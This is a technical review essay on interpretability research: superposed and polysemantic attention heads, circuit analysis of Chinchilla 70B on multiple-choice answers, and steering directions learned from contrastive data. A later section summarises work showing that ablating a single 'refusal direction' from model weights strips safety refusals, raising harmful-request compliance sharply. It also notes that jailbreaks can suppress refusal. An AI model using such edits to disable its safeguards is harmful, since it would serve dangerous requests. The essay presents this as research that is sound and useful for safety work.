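*Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023) gives a small hypothetical example in which two heads, X and Y, share the work of producing three answers, A, B and C, each in its own context. When X is active, it adds 1 to A's score and 2 to B's, and subtracts 2 from C's. When Y is active, it adds 1 to A's score and 2 to C's, and subtracts 2 from B's.

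| Right answer | Active heads | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | X and Y | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B | X | 1 | 2 | −2 |
| C | Y | 1 | −2 | 2 |

The right answer always gets the highest score, so two heads can handle three tasks. But neither head ever promotes A most strongly. When A is right, X promotes B most strongly and Y promotes C, and A wins only because their errors cancel. If a researcher removed X in that context, the model would answer C. Someone who studied the heads one at a time would have trouble working out how the model produces A.

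He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, call this attention superposition. They hypothesise that an attention layer contains many "attention units", each of which attends between certain pairs of tokens and reads and writes something interpretable. If these units are in superposition, one unit may be spread across several heads, and one head may contain several units. Jermyn and colleagues proposed the idea in 2023 with a toy example. According to Chughtai and colleagues, Jermyn's group later thought the example did not quite qualify. He, Wang and colleagues credit Jermyn's group with a clearer constructed example from 2024, in which two heads hold five known units.

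When several heads compute something together, as He and colleagues point out, the attention pattern of any one of them does not explain the mechanism and may be misleading, because it also reflects the head's other roles. Removing a head with several roles can mislead in a similar way, because it disrupts all of them at once.

### A head that counts and makes acronyms

Janiak and colleagues (2023) found a head in a four-layer transformer that serves different functions in different contexts. The reviews cite this study as evidence that heads are polysemantic. One head in a very small model is weak support for a general claim about heads, but there is a well-documented case in a larger model.

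In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) looked for heads that turn an item in an ordered sequence into the next item, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "first" into "second". They passed each item through the embedding, the first MLP layer, the head's $W_{OV}$ and the final map to logits, and checked whether the next item scored higher than any other in the sequence. They counted a head as a successor head if it passed this test on more than half of the items. They found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 models ranging from 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

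The best successor head in Pythia-1.4B is L12H0, meaning head 0 in layer 12. To find out what it does on ordinary text, Gould and colleagues took 128 passages from the model's training data, replaced the head's direct contribution to the output with its average, and looked at which predictions got worse. They sorted the cases into four behaviours:

- succession, such as predicting "15" after "14- and"
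- acronyms, such as starting "MT" after "Microsoft Test Manager ("
- copying a token from earlier in the text
- "greater-than", where the right token comes later in a sequence but is not the next item.

Succession accounted for about 38% of the head's reduction in loss, and about 29% fitted none of the four behaviours. The sorting is fairly rough because it relies on which tokens the head attended to and which token was correct. A case can count as copying just because the correct token had occurred before and the head attended to it. Still, acronyms and succession are hard to see as the same task.

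Gould and colleagues were surprised that the two tasks can compete in the same context. After "the First Limited Corporation", the head might help with either "Second" or "FLC". In the toy models of superposition, features can share space with little interference because they rarely occur together, so we would not expect this pairing from the theory. Perhaps keeping a head's tasks in separate contexts matters less because the head has spare room.

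### Inspecting all 144 heads

L12H0 could be unusual in having more than one role. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues examined every head in GPT-2 small to estimate how common such heads are (*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, 2024).

They trained a sparse autoencoder for each attention layer. Just before the final linear map, each of the layer's 12 heads holds a vector of 64 numbers. Kissane and colleagues joined these end to end and trained the autoencoder on the result. Each learned direction $d_i$ then consists of 12 slices, one per head, and the share of it that belongs to head $k$ is

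$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k}\rVert}{\sum_{j} \lVert d_{i,j}\rVert}$$

where $d_{i,k}$ is the slice for head $k$. A share close to 1 means that the direction comes almost entirely from that head. For each head they took the ten directions with the highest shares and examined the text that activates them.

In 14 of the 144 heads, all ten directions were closely related. Kissane and colleagues treat these 14 heads as candidates for having only one role each, and estimate that about 90% of the 144 heads do at least two tasks.

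They checked one head, 10.2 (head 2 in layer 10), without using the autoencoder. Its top directions suggested two unrelated behaviours: copying a digit from earlier in the text, as in "Image 2/8 ... Image 5/8", and predicting the random-looking characters at the end of a web address. They built a set of examples for each task and removed each head in layer 10 in turn. On both sets, removing 10.2 raised the loss more than removing any other head in the layer. This is good evidence that 10.2 contributes to both tasks, but 10.2 is only one of about 130 heads that supposedly have several roles.

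Kissane and colleagues say that their method cannot prove that a head has only one role, since ten directions are a small sample of what the head does. They add that they may have missed some single-role heads, either because the pattern was too abstract to notice in a small sample or because the autoencoder learned spurious directions. The second caveat makes the abstract's "at least 90%" too strong.

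The estimate also depends on how strictly they applied the test. In random samples from each layer, they judged about 80% of the learned directions interpretable. Suppose one uninterpretable direction was enough to fail a head, and each of a head's ten directions had an independent 80% chance of being interpretable. Then a head with a single role would pass only $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%, of the time. Even if every head had one role, we would expect about 15 of the 144 to pass, close to the actual 14. These assumptions may well be wrong. The directions most closely tied to a head could be easier to interpret than average, and a sensible inspector might ignore uninterpretable ones. Even so, I would not put much weight on the exact figure of 90%.

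Wang and colleagues knew that some heads in their circuit signal the position of the repeated name, but not how. The learned directions helped explain this. Kissane and colleagues found directions that track whether the name came before or after the word "and". They then changed the names and added filler text, which changed the names' positions and the distance between them but kept their order relative to "and". The activations from these altered sentences preserved 93% of the logit difference, measured against deleting the relevant outputs. Replacing only "and" with "alongside" preserved 43%. So a head's place in a circuit can be clear even when understanding what it signals requires looking at smaller parts.

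### Looking for jobs that heads share

Chughtai and colleagues originally chose to study factual recall because they hoped to find a real example of head superposition. A model probably stores many more kinds of facts than it has heads, so it might use different combinations of heads for different kinds of questions, as in the example with X and Y. For this to work, information about the question would have to reach the final token and influence which heads are active there.

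In Pythia-2.8B, they found too little of this to support the explanation. Many of the relevant heads respond in much the same way whatever the question is. Given "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", some heads attend to "Colosseum" and promote words related to it, such as "Italy" and "Rome". Others attend to "country" and promote many different countries. The model outputs "Italy" because both groups promote it. The heads that attend to the subject can promote irrelevant words, and one of them still promotes "basketball" when the prompt is about which country Michael Jordan is from.

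Here several heads do one job, but this is much less of a problem than superposition because a person can describe each head's contribution separately, and the contributions add up. Chughtai and colleagues also found heads that attend to both the subject and the question. Because a head's output is a sum over positions, they could separate the part that comes from the subject ("Colosseum") from the part that comes from the question ("country"). They concluded that factual recall had not given them the example they wanted, though they still thought one would be worth finding.

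He et al. found more sharing with a different approach. They replaced each attention layer with thousands of much smaller heads, each writing in a single direction, and trained these to reproduce the original layer's output. In Pythia-160M, each layer has about 6,000 of these learned units, compared with 12 original heads, and only 64 are active on any token. They then counted how many original heads were needed to account for 90% of each unit.

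| Original heads needed | Approximate share of learned units |
|---|---|
| One | 1/2 |
| Two | 1/4 |
| Three | 1/8 |
| More than three | 1/8 |

In their summary, He et al. say that about 25% of units are spread across several heads. This matches the share that needs three or more heads, while about half need at least two.

Some of this spread could come from the method. The learned units only approximate the original layer, and a different training run or dictionary size might divide the work differently. The units are also not fully independent, because He et al. made groups of 64 units in Pythia-160M share queries and keys to limit the number of parameters. Some groups in their models had no clear common theme, which makes them rather like ordinary heads with several jobs.

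A job can still be spread across several units when the units are smaller. When Llama 3.1 8B reads "36+62=", three learned units carry information about the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and a third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three. No single unit represents 36, but each is simple to describe, and it is easy to see how they combine.

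### Heads that work well as units

Induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, are the best-known heads with a clear role. In Pythia-160M, He and colleagues found that one head contributed more than four times as much to this behaviour as any other. They leave open the question of why some units, such as induction, sit mostly in one head while others do not.

Kissane and colleagues found that two of the induction heads in GPT-2 small, 5.1 and 5.5, specialise. Head 5.1 mainly acts when at least two tokens in a row have repeated, while 5.5 needs only one. To test this, they took real text with longer repeats and changed a token so that only one repeated token still matched. The average attention that 5.1 paid to the token predicted by induction fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while for 5.5 it was still 0.43. Here the individual heads seem to be better units of analysis than their shared label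 suggested.

A good unit should also keep its role when the network uses it for a different task. The induction heads in the indirect-object circuit partly meet this standard, because they find repeated tokens there as they do elsewhere, although later heads use the result differently. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a more controlled example, in which a two-layer transformer was trained to label a handwritten character after seeing two labelled examples, one of them from the same class as that character. Early in training, the model found the matching example and copied its label. Later, it relied on memorised pairings of characters and labels, but it still needed the correct label to appear in the context to copy it.

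The second-layer heads behaved almost the same way under both strategies, attending to the correct label and copying it. The strategy changed because first-layer heads switched from attending to the previous token to attending to their own position. Singh and colleagues confirmed this by putting the second layer's final weights into earlier versions of the model. Apart from a short initial period, this made little difference to the model's behaviour.

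They also suspect, on preliminary evidence, that the same second-layer heads hold the memorised pairings in superposition. The layer has only eight heads for 12,800 classes of character. If they are right, these heads are good units for explaining how the model copies a label, but not how it selects which label to copy.

There is some evidence of specialised heads in larger models. Kadem and Zheng report that Basile and colleagues (2025) found individual heads in Mistral-7B that specialise in topics such as politics, nationality and numbers. Removing heads associated with countries hurt answers to geography questions but not to other kinds. This shows that a set of heads can be specific to a topic, but not that each head has only one role.

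### How broad can one role be?

A head that seems to have several roles may have one role that researchers have described too narrowly. Kissane et al. found hundreds of learned directions for induction, each specific to one token, such as "'board' comes next". He et al. have separate units for induction on last names, on abbreviations and in Italian. Counting each of these as a role would give an induction head hundreds of roles, although most people would say it has one.

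Chughtai and colleagues discuss a less obvious case, head L13H31 in Pythia-2.8B, which helps with questions about both sports and countries. When they ran the model on 10,000 prompts about facts, the words that the head promoted most included "locations", "cities" and "towns". They suggest that the head has only one role, promoting places, and that it promotes "basketball" because the word could be the start of "basketball stadium".

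This kind of reinterpretation can go too far, because a vague enough description will fit anything. A reasonable test is whether the broader description predicts what the head does on new text. "Promotes places" predicts that the head will promote words for kinds of places that nobody has checked. Chughtai and colleagues label another head, L21H9, "hedonism, wealth, sport, violence", because it promotes words to do with beer, stocks, tennis and guns. That label lists what they saw and gives little idea of what else the head will promote.

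Succession and "greater-than" could be one role for L12H0, because Gould and colleagues found that successor heads generally favour later items in a sequence over earlier ones. Acronyms don't fit a description based on sequence order. "Promotes a token related to the one it attends to" would cover everything L12H0 does, but it would also cover many other heads. L12H0 therefore still looks like a head with at least two roles.

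None of this establishes premise 3, that the defect does more harm in large models. Kadem and Zheng write that heads seem to take on more functions as models grow, but they give no measurements. None of these studies counts roles per head across model sizes, and the most thorough inspection covers only GPT-2 small.

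## Circuit analysis on a 70-billion-parameter model

To say that circuit analysis "stalled" on large models could mean any of these:

- Nobody studied a large model.
- Researchers found only the parts closest to the output, and not the rest of the circuit.
- Researchers found the parts but couldn't work out what they represent.

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, analysed Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters. Chinchilla is about 600 times the size of GPT-2 small, in which a circuit had been described only the year before. But a lot of circuit work in 2023 and 2024 used much smaller models. Chughtai and colleagues used a model with 2.8 billion parameters, and Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, stopped at the same size because searching larger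 models took too much compute. If circuit work stalled, it did so in roughly those two years, and the Chinchilla study is a good place to look for what went wrong.

### Picking the right letter

Lieberum and colleagues used MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on subjects from school biology to accounting. Each prompt gives a question and four options labelled A to D, and ends with "Answer: (", so the next token should be a letter. The model has to identify the correct option and the letter that labels it. The researchers studied only how it identifies the letter.

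| Chinchilla model | Accuracy when choosing a letter | Accuracy when scored on the answer's text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

Random guessing scores 25%. The 7-billion-parameter model seems to have learned a few of the answers but can't give the corresponding letters. The largest model was again the only one to beat chance on a synthetic test that required no knowledge, only picking the option that matched a given token.

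This made the task attractive, because nobody could have studied it in the smaller Chinchilla models. But a model doesn't need 70 billion parameters to match answers to letters. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that the smaller models failed because multiple-choice questions were rare in the training data, and Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, have since studied the same skill in models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. So the Chinchilla study tests whether the methods work on a large model, but it is weaker evidence about whether they can explain abilities that only large models have.

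### Forty-five parts near the output

Chinchilla has 80 layers with 64 heads each, which makes 5,120 heads and 80 MLP layers. Lieberum and colleagues treated each head and each whole MLP layer as one part. They first measured every part's direct effect, meaning what its output adds to the logits without passing through any later layer. Because the residual stream is a sum, one run per prompt gives this for all parts at once:

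$$\Delta(p) = \frac{1}{\mathrm{RMS}_p}\, W_U^{ABCD} f(p)$$

Here $f(p)$ is the part's output on prompt $p$, $\mathrm{RMS}_p$ is the model's final rescaling of the stream, and $W_U^{ABCD}$ converts the result into logits for the four letters. The net direct effect on a letter is its logit minus the mean of the four, so a part that raises all four equally has a net direct effect of zero. If a head adds 3 to the right letter and 1 to each of the others, the mean is 1.5 and its net direct effect on the right letter is 1.5.

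Of the model's parts, 45 (32 heads and 13 MLP layers), or less than 1%, accounted for 80% of the summed positive direct effect, averaged over 128 prompts. The sum leaves out parts that consistently push against the right letter.

Direct effects can be misleading, because a later layer may cancel what a component adds. Lieberum and colleagues therefore also measured total effects with activation patching. They replaced a component's activation with one from a question with a different correct answer, and measured how much the logit of that answer rose.

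The two measures agreed only loosely. The two parts with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, and Lieberum and colleagues had no satisfying explanation for this. Later layers may reduce logits that are too high, or backup heads may compensate for the patch. Head L24H18 (head 18 in layer 24) had a small direct effect but a large total one, because it works through other heads. On questions where B was the right answer, almost every part had a negative total effect, which Lieberum and colleagues could not explain.

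Patching all 45 parts together worked better and recovered most of the model's performance. This shows that the answer passes through these parts, but not how the model computes it. Earlier layers may have already computed the answer, and the patch carries over their results.

### How the answer reaches its letter

Lieberum and colleagues sorted the output heads into rough groups by where they attend. The "correct letter" heads attend from the final token to the correct letter and copy it into the prediction. Some heads attend to one fixed letter whatever the answer is, and others spread their attention evenly over all four letters. A last group attends to the final few tokens and may amplify an existing signal.

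It is unclear at first how the correct letter heads attend to the right letter. Each letter comes before the text of its option, and a transformer can only pass information forwards, so the position of "B" contains no information about the text of option B.

Lieberum and colleagues used path patching to trace part of the answer. Some earlier heads, including L24H18, attend from the final token to the end of the correct option's text, and the researchers call these heads "content gatherers". Their output at the final token shapes the queries of the correct letter heads, which then pick out the matching letter. A diffuse set of MLP layers supplies the identity of each letter, and this set differs between correct letter heads.

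Nobody knows how the content gatherers identify the right option. Lieberum and colleagues speculate that the gatherers match a compressed version of the question against each option, and describe the rest of the circuit as undiscovered. The study stalled in the sense that it found only the output end of the circuit. However, this is weak evidence that the rest would have been hard to find, because the team spent most of its effort on a different problem.

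### What the correct letter heads represent

To find out what information the correct letter heads use, Lieberum and colleagues collected each head's queries at the final token and its keys at the four letters, and subtracted the averages. They then applied singular value decomposition, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, and kept three directions. These captured about 65–80% of the variance, and the heads worked as well with the three-dimensional queries and keys as with the full ones.

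Three dimensions is about what we should expect, though, because the average keys for A, B, C and D are four points, and any four points fit in a three-dimensional space. In L40H62, the head with the largest direct effect, they form a tetrahedron. The compression shows that the heads tell four labels apart and need little other information to do it, but not whether a corner of the tetrahedron represents "the letter B" or "the second item in a list".

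Lieberum and colleagues guessed that it meant the position in the list. If so, directions found with the labels A to D should still work with other labels.

| Change to the prompt | What happened |
|---|---|
| Different separators, or no introductory sentence | No significant difference |
| Random capital letters, such as O, E, B, P | The three directions recovered a third to a half of the loss |
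| The numbers 1 to 4 | The heads seemed to contribute nothing, and Chinchilla itself did badly |

The result with numbers is hard to interpret because Chinchilla performed poorly on them even without any patching, so there may have been no working mechanism to explain. The random letters are a fairer test, and the results with them only partly support the hypothesis.

The geometry suggests how a hypothesis can be only partly confirmed. With unfamiliar labels, the keys and queries pointed in roughly the same directions as before but were shorter. Suppose the correct label's dot product with the query is 4 higher than each of the other three. The softmax then gives it a weight of $e^4/(e^4+3)$, or about 95%. If the query and the keys all shrink by half, the difference falls from 4 to 1 and the weight to about 48%. A head could therefore represent list positions correctly and still pick the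 letter poorly.

Lieberum and colleagues conclude that the heads use a fairly general "Nth item" feature and something specific to the letters A to D. They also describe the heads in short pseudocode, in which a head looks up the right item's number, finds the label with that number and copies it. They warn that these names are only approximately right, and that it is hard to express in code how the heads would treat labels such as 1, 2, C and D.

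The newer study gives the list-position idea some support. Wong and colleagues trained probes to identify the right option, then shuffled the letters while keeping the options in the same order. Just after the last option, the probes could still find the right option's position but not its new letter. Close to the answer, this reversed. The models seem to identify the position first and look up its letter later, although patching the probes' directions had little effect until the final token. In Qwen3-8B, list position also seemed to be entangled with alphabetical order, much as in Chinchilla, while Llama-3.2-3B depended more on position alone.

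### Finding parts was easier than understanding them

The methods for locating parts also worked on a model 600 times larger. Trying to identify what those parts represent gave mixed results, even for the most promising group of heads on one narrow task. Lieberum and colleagues saw the same imbalance across the field, which had made good progress on tracing where information flows but slow progress on working out what it is.

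Bad units may explain this, and one remark in the study supports that explanation. Lieberum and colleagues treated each MLP layer as a single part only because they weren't examining MLPs closely. They suggest that future work should use neurons or possibly groups of neurons instead.

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, have since tried using groups of neurons as the unit of analysis. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on ten million prompts and looked for neurons that repeatedly matter together. One group of six neurons, spread over six layers, makes words that start with a vowel more likely after "an". Removing any one of the six has almost no effect, but removing all of them changes most predictions substantially. Of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, keeping only the group and four others that matter on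 a large share of all prompts largely preserves the prediction, so the group is clearly a better unit here than the single neuron.

However, only 10.3% of new prompts had a group that explained the contribution of at least one layer, and only 3.3% had one that explained the contributions of at least twelve. Shilov and colleagues say that some of the remaining computation may not be sparse in neurons, and that their method may have missed some groups.

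Lieberum and colleagues found messy features on a set of prompts where they expected little superposition. All the prompts had the same format, so an attention head's other functions should rarely have interfered. They didn't measure superposition, but the result makes it less plausible that superposition, the usual explanation for missing natural units, is the whole cause.

By this point they had also stopped using whole heads as units. They had reduced each head's queries and keys to three directions, but still couldn't say exactly what those directions meant. A defender of the missing-units explanation could reply that the directions mix two features, list position and letter identity, and that a better method would separate them. This may be right, but then the problem is no longer that heads do several unrelated jobs. Alternatively, Chinchilla may have learned a single list-position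 feature that works best on the labels it saw most often in training. In that case, no choice of units will give a tidy description, because the feature itself is messy.

### Circuits across model sizes

According to Premise 3, bad units of analysis do more harm in larger models. We can't test this by studying one model, so we need to compare the same circuits in models of several sizes.

Tigges and colleagues searched Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters for the circuits behind four simple tasks, including indirect object identification. They used a gradient-based method to score every connection between attention heads and MLP layers, then kept the smallest circuit that reached at least 80% of the model's performance.

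For indirect objects, they found much the same algorithm in models from 160 million parameters upwards, with small differences. For example, only the 160-million-parameter model had no duplicate token heads in its circuit. Individual heads were less stable. One head in that model started copying names after about 4 billion tokens of training and stopped at about 30 billion, and other heads took over. Heads therefore do badly on stability, one of the five tests of a natural unit, although the roles they fill are quite stable.

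Larger models also had larger circuits, with correlations between 0.6 and 0.9 depending on the task. A larger circuit takes more work to describe, but its parts aren't necessarily worse. Overall, these results count mildly against premise 3. But Chinchilla is 25 times the size of the largest model in which the researchers found circuits, and they warn that harder tasks might show different trends.

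*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (Bali, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for the premise. It compared attention heads across models that had the same design but started training from different random values. Heads in the middle layers were the least stable, especially in deeper models, while the residual stream was comparatively stable. So heads may get less stable as models get deeper. Tigges and colleagues' results suggest that this instability matters less if other heads end up doing the same jobs.

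In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) argues that size is the wrong variable. He counted how many attention heads he had to remove to cut a model's performance on three tasks by 80%.

| Task | Pythia 160M / 1.4B / 6.9B | Qwen2.5 0.5B / 1.5B / 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 5 / 2 / 3 | 1 / 1 / 1 |
| Induction | over 20 / 22 / 28 | 2 / 6 / 6 |
| Factual recall, on facts that all models in the family know | 135 / 50 / 93 | 1 / 1 / 1 |

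Neither family shows a consistent trend with size. The smallest Pythia model can't do the induction task, so its figure on that task means little. Venkatesh attributes the gap between the families to grouped query attention, a design in which several heads share the same keys and values, but concedes that the families also differ in their training data and methods.

The Qwen figures may overstate how simple its circuits are. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, six heads share each set of values, so removing one set disrupts half the heads in a layer. In the two larger Qwen models, the critical head for both indirect objects and factual recall is in the first layer. Removing it may damage the model's processing of text in general, in which case we would learn little about either task. Even if the circuits are this concentrated, that only makes them easier to locate.

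### Later work at 70 billion parameters

Some more recent studies have gone further in describing what parts of large models represent. *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) examines how a 70-billion-parameter Llama model picks items from a list, such as the only fruit. It reports attention heads whose queries at the final token seem to encode the question "is this a fruit?". Copying those queries into a prompt that asks for a vehicle from a different list makes the heads attend to the fruit in that list instead.

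Patching one such head often had too little effect to change the answer, so the researchers trained a mask to select a small set of heads and patched them together. Patching heads selected using object categories made the model choose the intended item 86% of the time. The same heads worked for people's professions (84%), less well for nationalities (50%), and hardly at all for rhymes (4%). They also did badly when the question came before the list, apparently because the model can then mark the matching items as it reads them.

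The "Nth item" hypothesis only partly passed this kind of test. The description of the heads predicts their behavior on new lists, in other formats and even in other languages, and its failures help show where it stops applying. Attention heads were good enough units for this in a model as large as Chinchilla, although the account covers only the filtering step and needs a set of heads.

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) relied much less on heads in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. They gave Llama models with 70 and 405 billion parameters short stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, then asked what one of them believes a container holds. They point out that ordinary patching shows where information flows but not what the information is. To identify it, they first wrote down an algorithm the model might be using, in which it tracks whether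 each character, container and drink came first or second, and uses that order to look up the answer.

Under this algorithm, copying the final token's activation from one story into another should have a surprising result. Suppose the drinks in one story are beer and then coffee, and the correct answer is "coffee". In the other story, the correct answer is "tea", its first drink. If the activation from the tea story contains the answer itself, copying it into the coffee story should produce "tea". If it contains only the position "first", the model should output "beer". In the 70-billion-parameter model, copying the activation between layers 34 and 52 gave "beer", and copying it after layer 56 gave "tea".

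The order information closely resembles the "Nth item" feature in Chinchilla, but Prakash and colleagues identified it more convincingly. They searched for variables they had already named and located the order information in small subspaces of the residual stream. This did not require a complete list of the model's parts, so their success fits the missing-units explanation better than the filter heads do.

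## Directions chosen from contrastive data

Prakash and colleagues needed a guess about the algorithm the model uses, but not a list of its parts. Other methods need only contrastive data, meaning two sets of inputs that differ in one concept and otherwise match. A researcher computes a single direction for the concept from a model's activations on the two sets. According to Premise 4, these methods advanced on large models because they never required dividing the network into parts.

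### Three ways to compute a direction

The simplest direction is the difference of means, $r = \mu^+ - \mu^-$, where $\mu^+$ is the average activation at some layer and token on inputs with the concept, and $\mu^-$ is the average on inputs without it.

Another option is to pair each input with a similar one that lacks the concept, subtract one activation from the other, and take the first principal component of the differences, which is the direction along which they vary most. Principal component analysis normally starts by subtracting the average, which would remove the shift that all the pairs share, so the researcher can first reverse the sign of half the differences. Suppose each pair differs by 2 along the target direction, plus random variation with a variance of 1 in every direction. After the sign changes, the variance is 5 along the target direction and 1 in directions perpendicular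 to it, so the first component points along the target. If the pairs also differed in topic, with a variance of 9 along some other direction, the first component would point along that direction instead.

A researcher can also train a linear probe, which gives an activation $h$ the score $w^\top h + b$. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the scores separate the two sets, and the weights $w$ are the direction. Unlike the difference of means, this direction depends on how much the activations vary within each set.

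Whichever method produced the direction, the researcher can take its dot product with an activation to read the concept, or use it as a steering vector.

### Reading and steering truthfulness

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, presented this approach as a top-down alternative to the study of neurons and circuits. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Design inputs that bring out the concept. One template shows the model a text and asks about the amount of truthfulness, say, in it.
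2. Record the activations, usually at the last token.
3. Fit a linear model, usually the first principal component of paired differences.

Between 5 and 128 examples are typically enough to find a direction. The template matters, because accuracy fell when the prompts contained only the texts, without the question.

They tested the method on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Without steering, a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model assigned the highest probability to the true answer on 35.9% of questions in a zero-shot test. Steering raised this to 54.0%, the best result on TruthfulQA at the time.

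Using the same direction for every question raised accuracy by only 6.5 points, to 42.4%. The 18.1-point gain came from running each question under two extra prompts, "Give a truthful answer" and "Give an untruthful answer", and adding the difference between the resulting activations. This method takes more than three times as much computation.

Reading worked better than steering. Zou and colleagues also picked the answer with the highest reading along the truthfulness direction, and accuracy in the 70-billion-parameter model was 69.8%, compared with 29.9% under standard scoring. Some of this gap comes from the weak baseline, since asking the model to rate each answer's truthfulness in words gave 59.2%. Still, the method used about ten examples, in the same year that Lieberum and colleagues were struggling to interpret a few heads in a model of the same size.

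### Why no list of features is needed

Suppose an activation is a sum of feature directions, $h = \sum_i a_i d_i$, where $a_i$ is how active feature $i$ is. The features may be in superposition. Averaging over each set and subtracting gives

$$r = \sum_i \left(\bar a_i^{+} - \bar a_i^{-}\right) d_i$$

where $\bar a_i^{+}$ and $\bar a_i^{-}$ are the average activities of feature $i$ in the two sets. Any feature with the same average in both sets drops out, even if nobody has ever identified it. The researcher therefore has to balance the other features but does not have to name them. To work out the connection between two features in a circuit, by contrast, a researcher needs the directions of both.

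Balance is only approximate in a finite sample. If a feature's activity has standard deviation $\sigma$ and each set contains $n$ independent inputs, its mean activity will differ between the sets by about $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$ by chance. With 128 inputs per set, that is about $\sigma/8$.

It also doesn't matter what individual neurons mean. Suppose we rotate the whole activation space with a matrix $Q$, so that every coordinate becomes a mixture of the old ones. The averages rotate too, so the new direction is $Qr$, and the reading is

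$$(Qr)^\top (Qh) = r^\top Q^\top Q h = r^\top h$$

Rotating the activations and recomputing the direction from the same contrastive data leaves the reading unchanged. The same is true of principal components, and of ordinary probes whose training treats all directions alike. It isn't true of the sparse probes that Gurnee and colleagues used, because limiting the number of neurons ties the probe to particular coordinates.

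The argument depends on features adding together and on the concept shifting the average activation. A difference of means would miss a concept that changes only the spread of the activations.

### When the sets differ in something else

Suppose the two sets differ by 2 along the target feature and by 1 along an unwanted feature at right angles to it. With unit vectors $t$ and $u$ for the two features, the direction is $r = 2t + u$. Its length is $\sqrt5$, and its cosine with the target is $2/\sqrt5$, or about 0.89.

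Although $r$ has a cosine of 0.89 with the target, steering along it moves the unwanted feature half as far as the target. Readings along $r$ also mix the two features. An input with no target activity and an unwanted activity of 4 gets the same reading as an input with a target activity of 2 and no unwanted activity. Small imbalances also add up. If twelve unwanted features each differ by 1 and all the feature directions are at right angles, the length of $r$ is 4 and its cosine with the target falls to 0.5.

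A probe can do better or worse than this. If the two features vary independently within each set, the direction that best separates the sets, the Fisher discriminant, weights each feature by its difference in means divided by its variance.

| Variance of target | Variance of unwanted feature | Weights on target and unwanted feature | Cosine with target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 and 0.25 | 0.99 |
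| 1 | 1 | 2 and 1 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 2 and 4 | 0.45 |

In the last row, the unwanted feature has half the target's difference between the sets and half its standard deviation within them. The two features therefore distinguish the sets equally well, but the probe gives the unwanted one twice the weight. A probe can be very accurate and still point mostly along something other than the intended concept.

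Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind took harmful prompts from one dataset and harmless prompts from another, and found that the two sets were formatted differently. For example, they differed in whether prompts ended in a bracket. Probes could detect these differences, so the researchers had to standardise the formatting. They used a sparse autoencoder to find the differences, although they think they could have found them without one.

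### The refusal direction

The best-known direction comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they took 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and computed the difference between the two sets' mean activations at every layer, at each formatting token between the instruction and the reply. They used another 32 instructions of each kind to choose the single direction that controlled refusal best and changed the model's other behaviour least.

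They tested the chosen direction in two ways. To remove it, they subtracted each activation's component along it, at every layer and token:

$$h' = h - \hat r\,\hat r^\top h$$

where $\hat r$ is $r$ scaled to length 1. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, and removing the direction made them refuse far fewer. Adding the direction at a single layer made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

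Removing the direction also worked on the largest models, but not equally well. Arditi and colleagues edited the models' weights to remove it permanently, then tested them on 159 harmful requests. Qwen 72B complied with 78.0% of the requests, up from 8.5% before the edit. Llama 2 70B complied with only 4.4% with its default system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) and 62.9% without it.

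The two sets of instructions differ in at least two ways, as in the worked example. One set is harmful, and the model is about to refuse it, so the contrast alone cannot show whether the resulting direction represents harmfulness or refusal. According to *Minionese* (2026), later work by Zhao and colleagues (2025) found a harmfulness direction at the instruction and a separate refusal direction at the tokens after it. Some jailbreaks suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. Arditi and colleagues were probably right to call their direction a refusal direction, because they measured it after the instruction and selected it for its effect on refusal.

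### Directions in commercial models

Researchers have since applied these methods to commercial models. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) summarises a study in which Sofroniew and colleagues found directions for emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Steering along them changed the model's preferences and how often it misbehaved. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes persona vectors, which are differences of means for personality traits. An automated procedure can compute a persona vector from just a description of the trait, and developers can use the vector to monitor or suppress that trait. Google has also added probes to production deployments, according to the acknowledgements in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026).

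The factual part of premise 4 therefore looks well supported. These methods worked on models with 70 billion parameters in 2023 and 2024, and companies now find them useful enough to deploy. It is harder to establish whether they worked because they need no units. One way to test this is to compare them with methods that use a large set of learned units.

### Directions against sparse autoencoder features

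A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its directions without concept labels. If these directions were natural units, we might expect them to be good for recognising concepts and for changing the model's behaviour.

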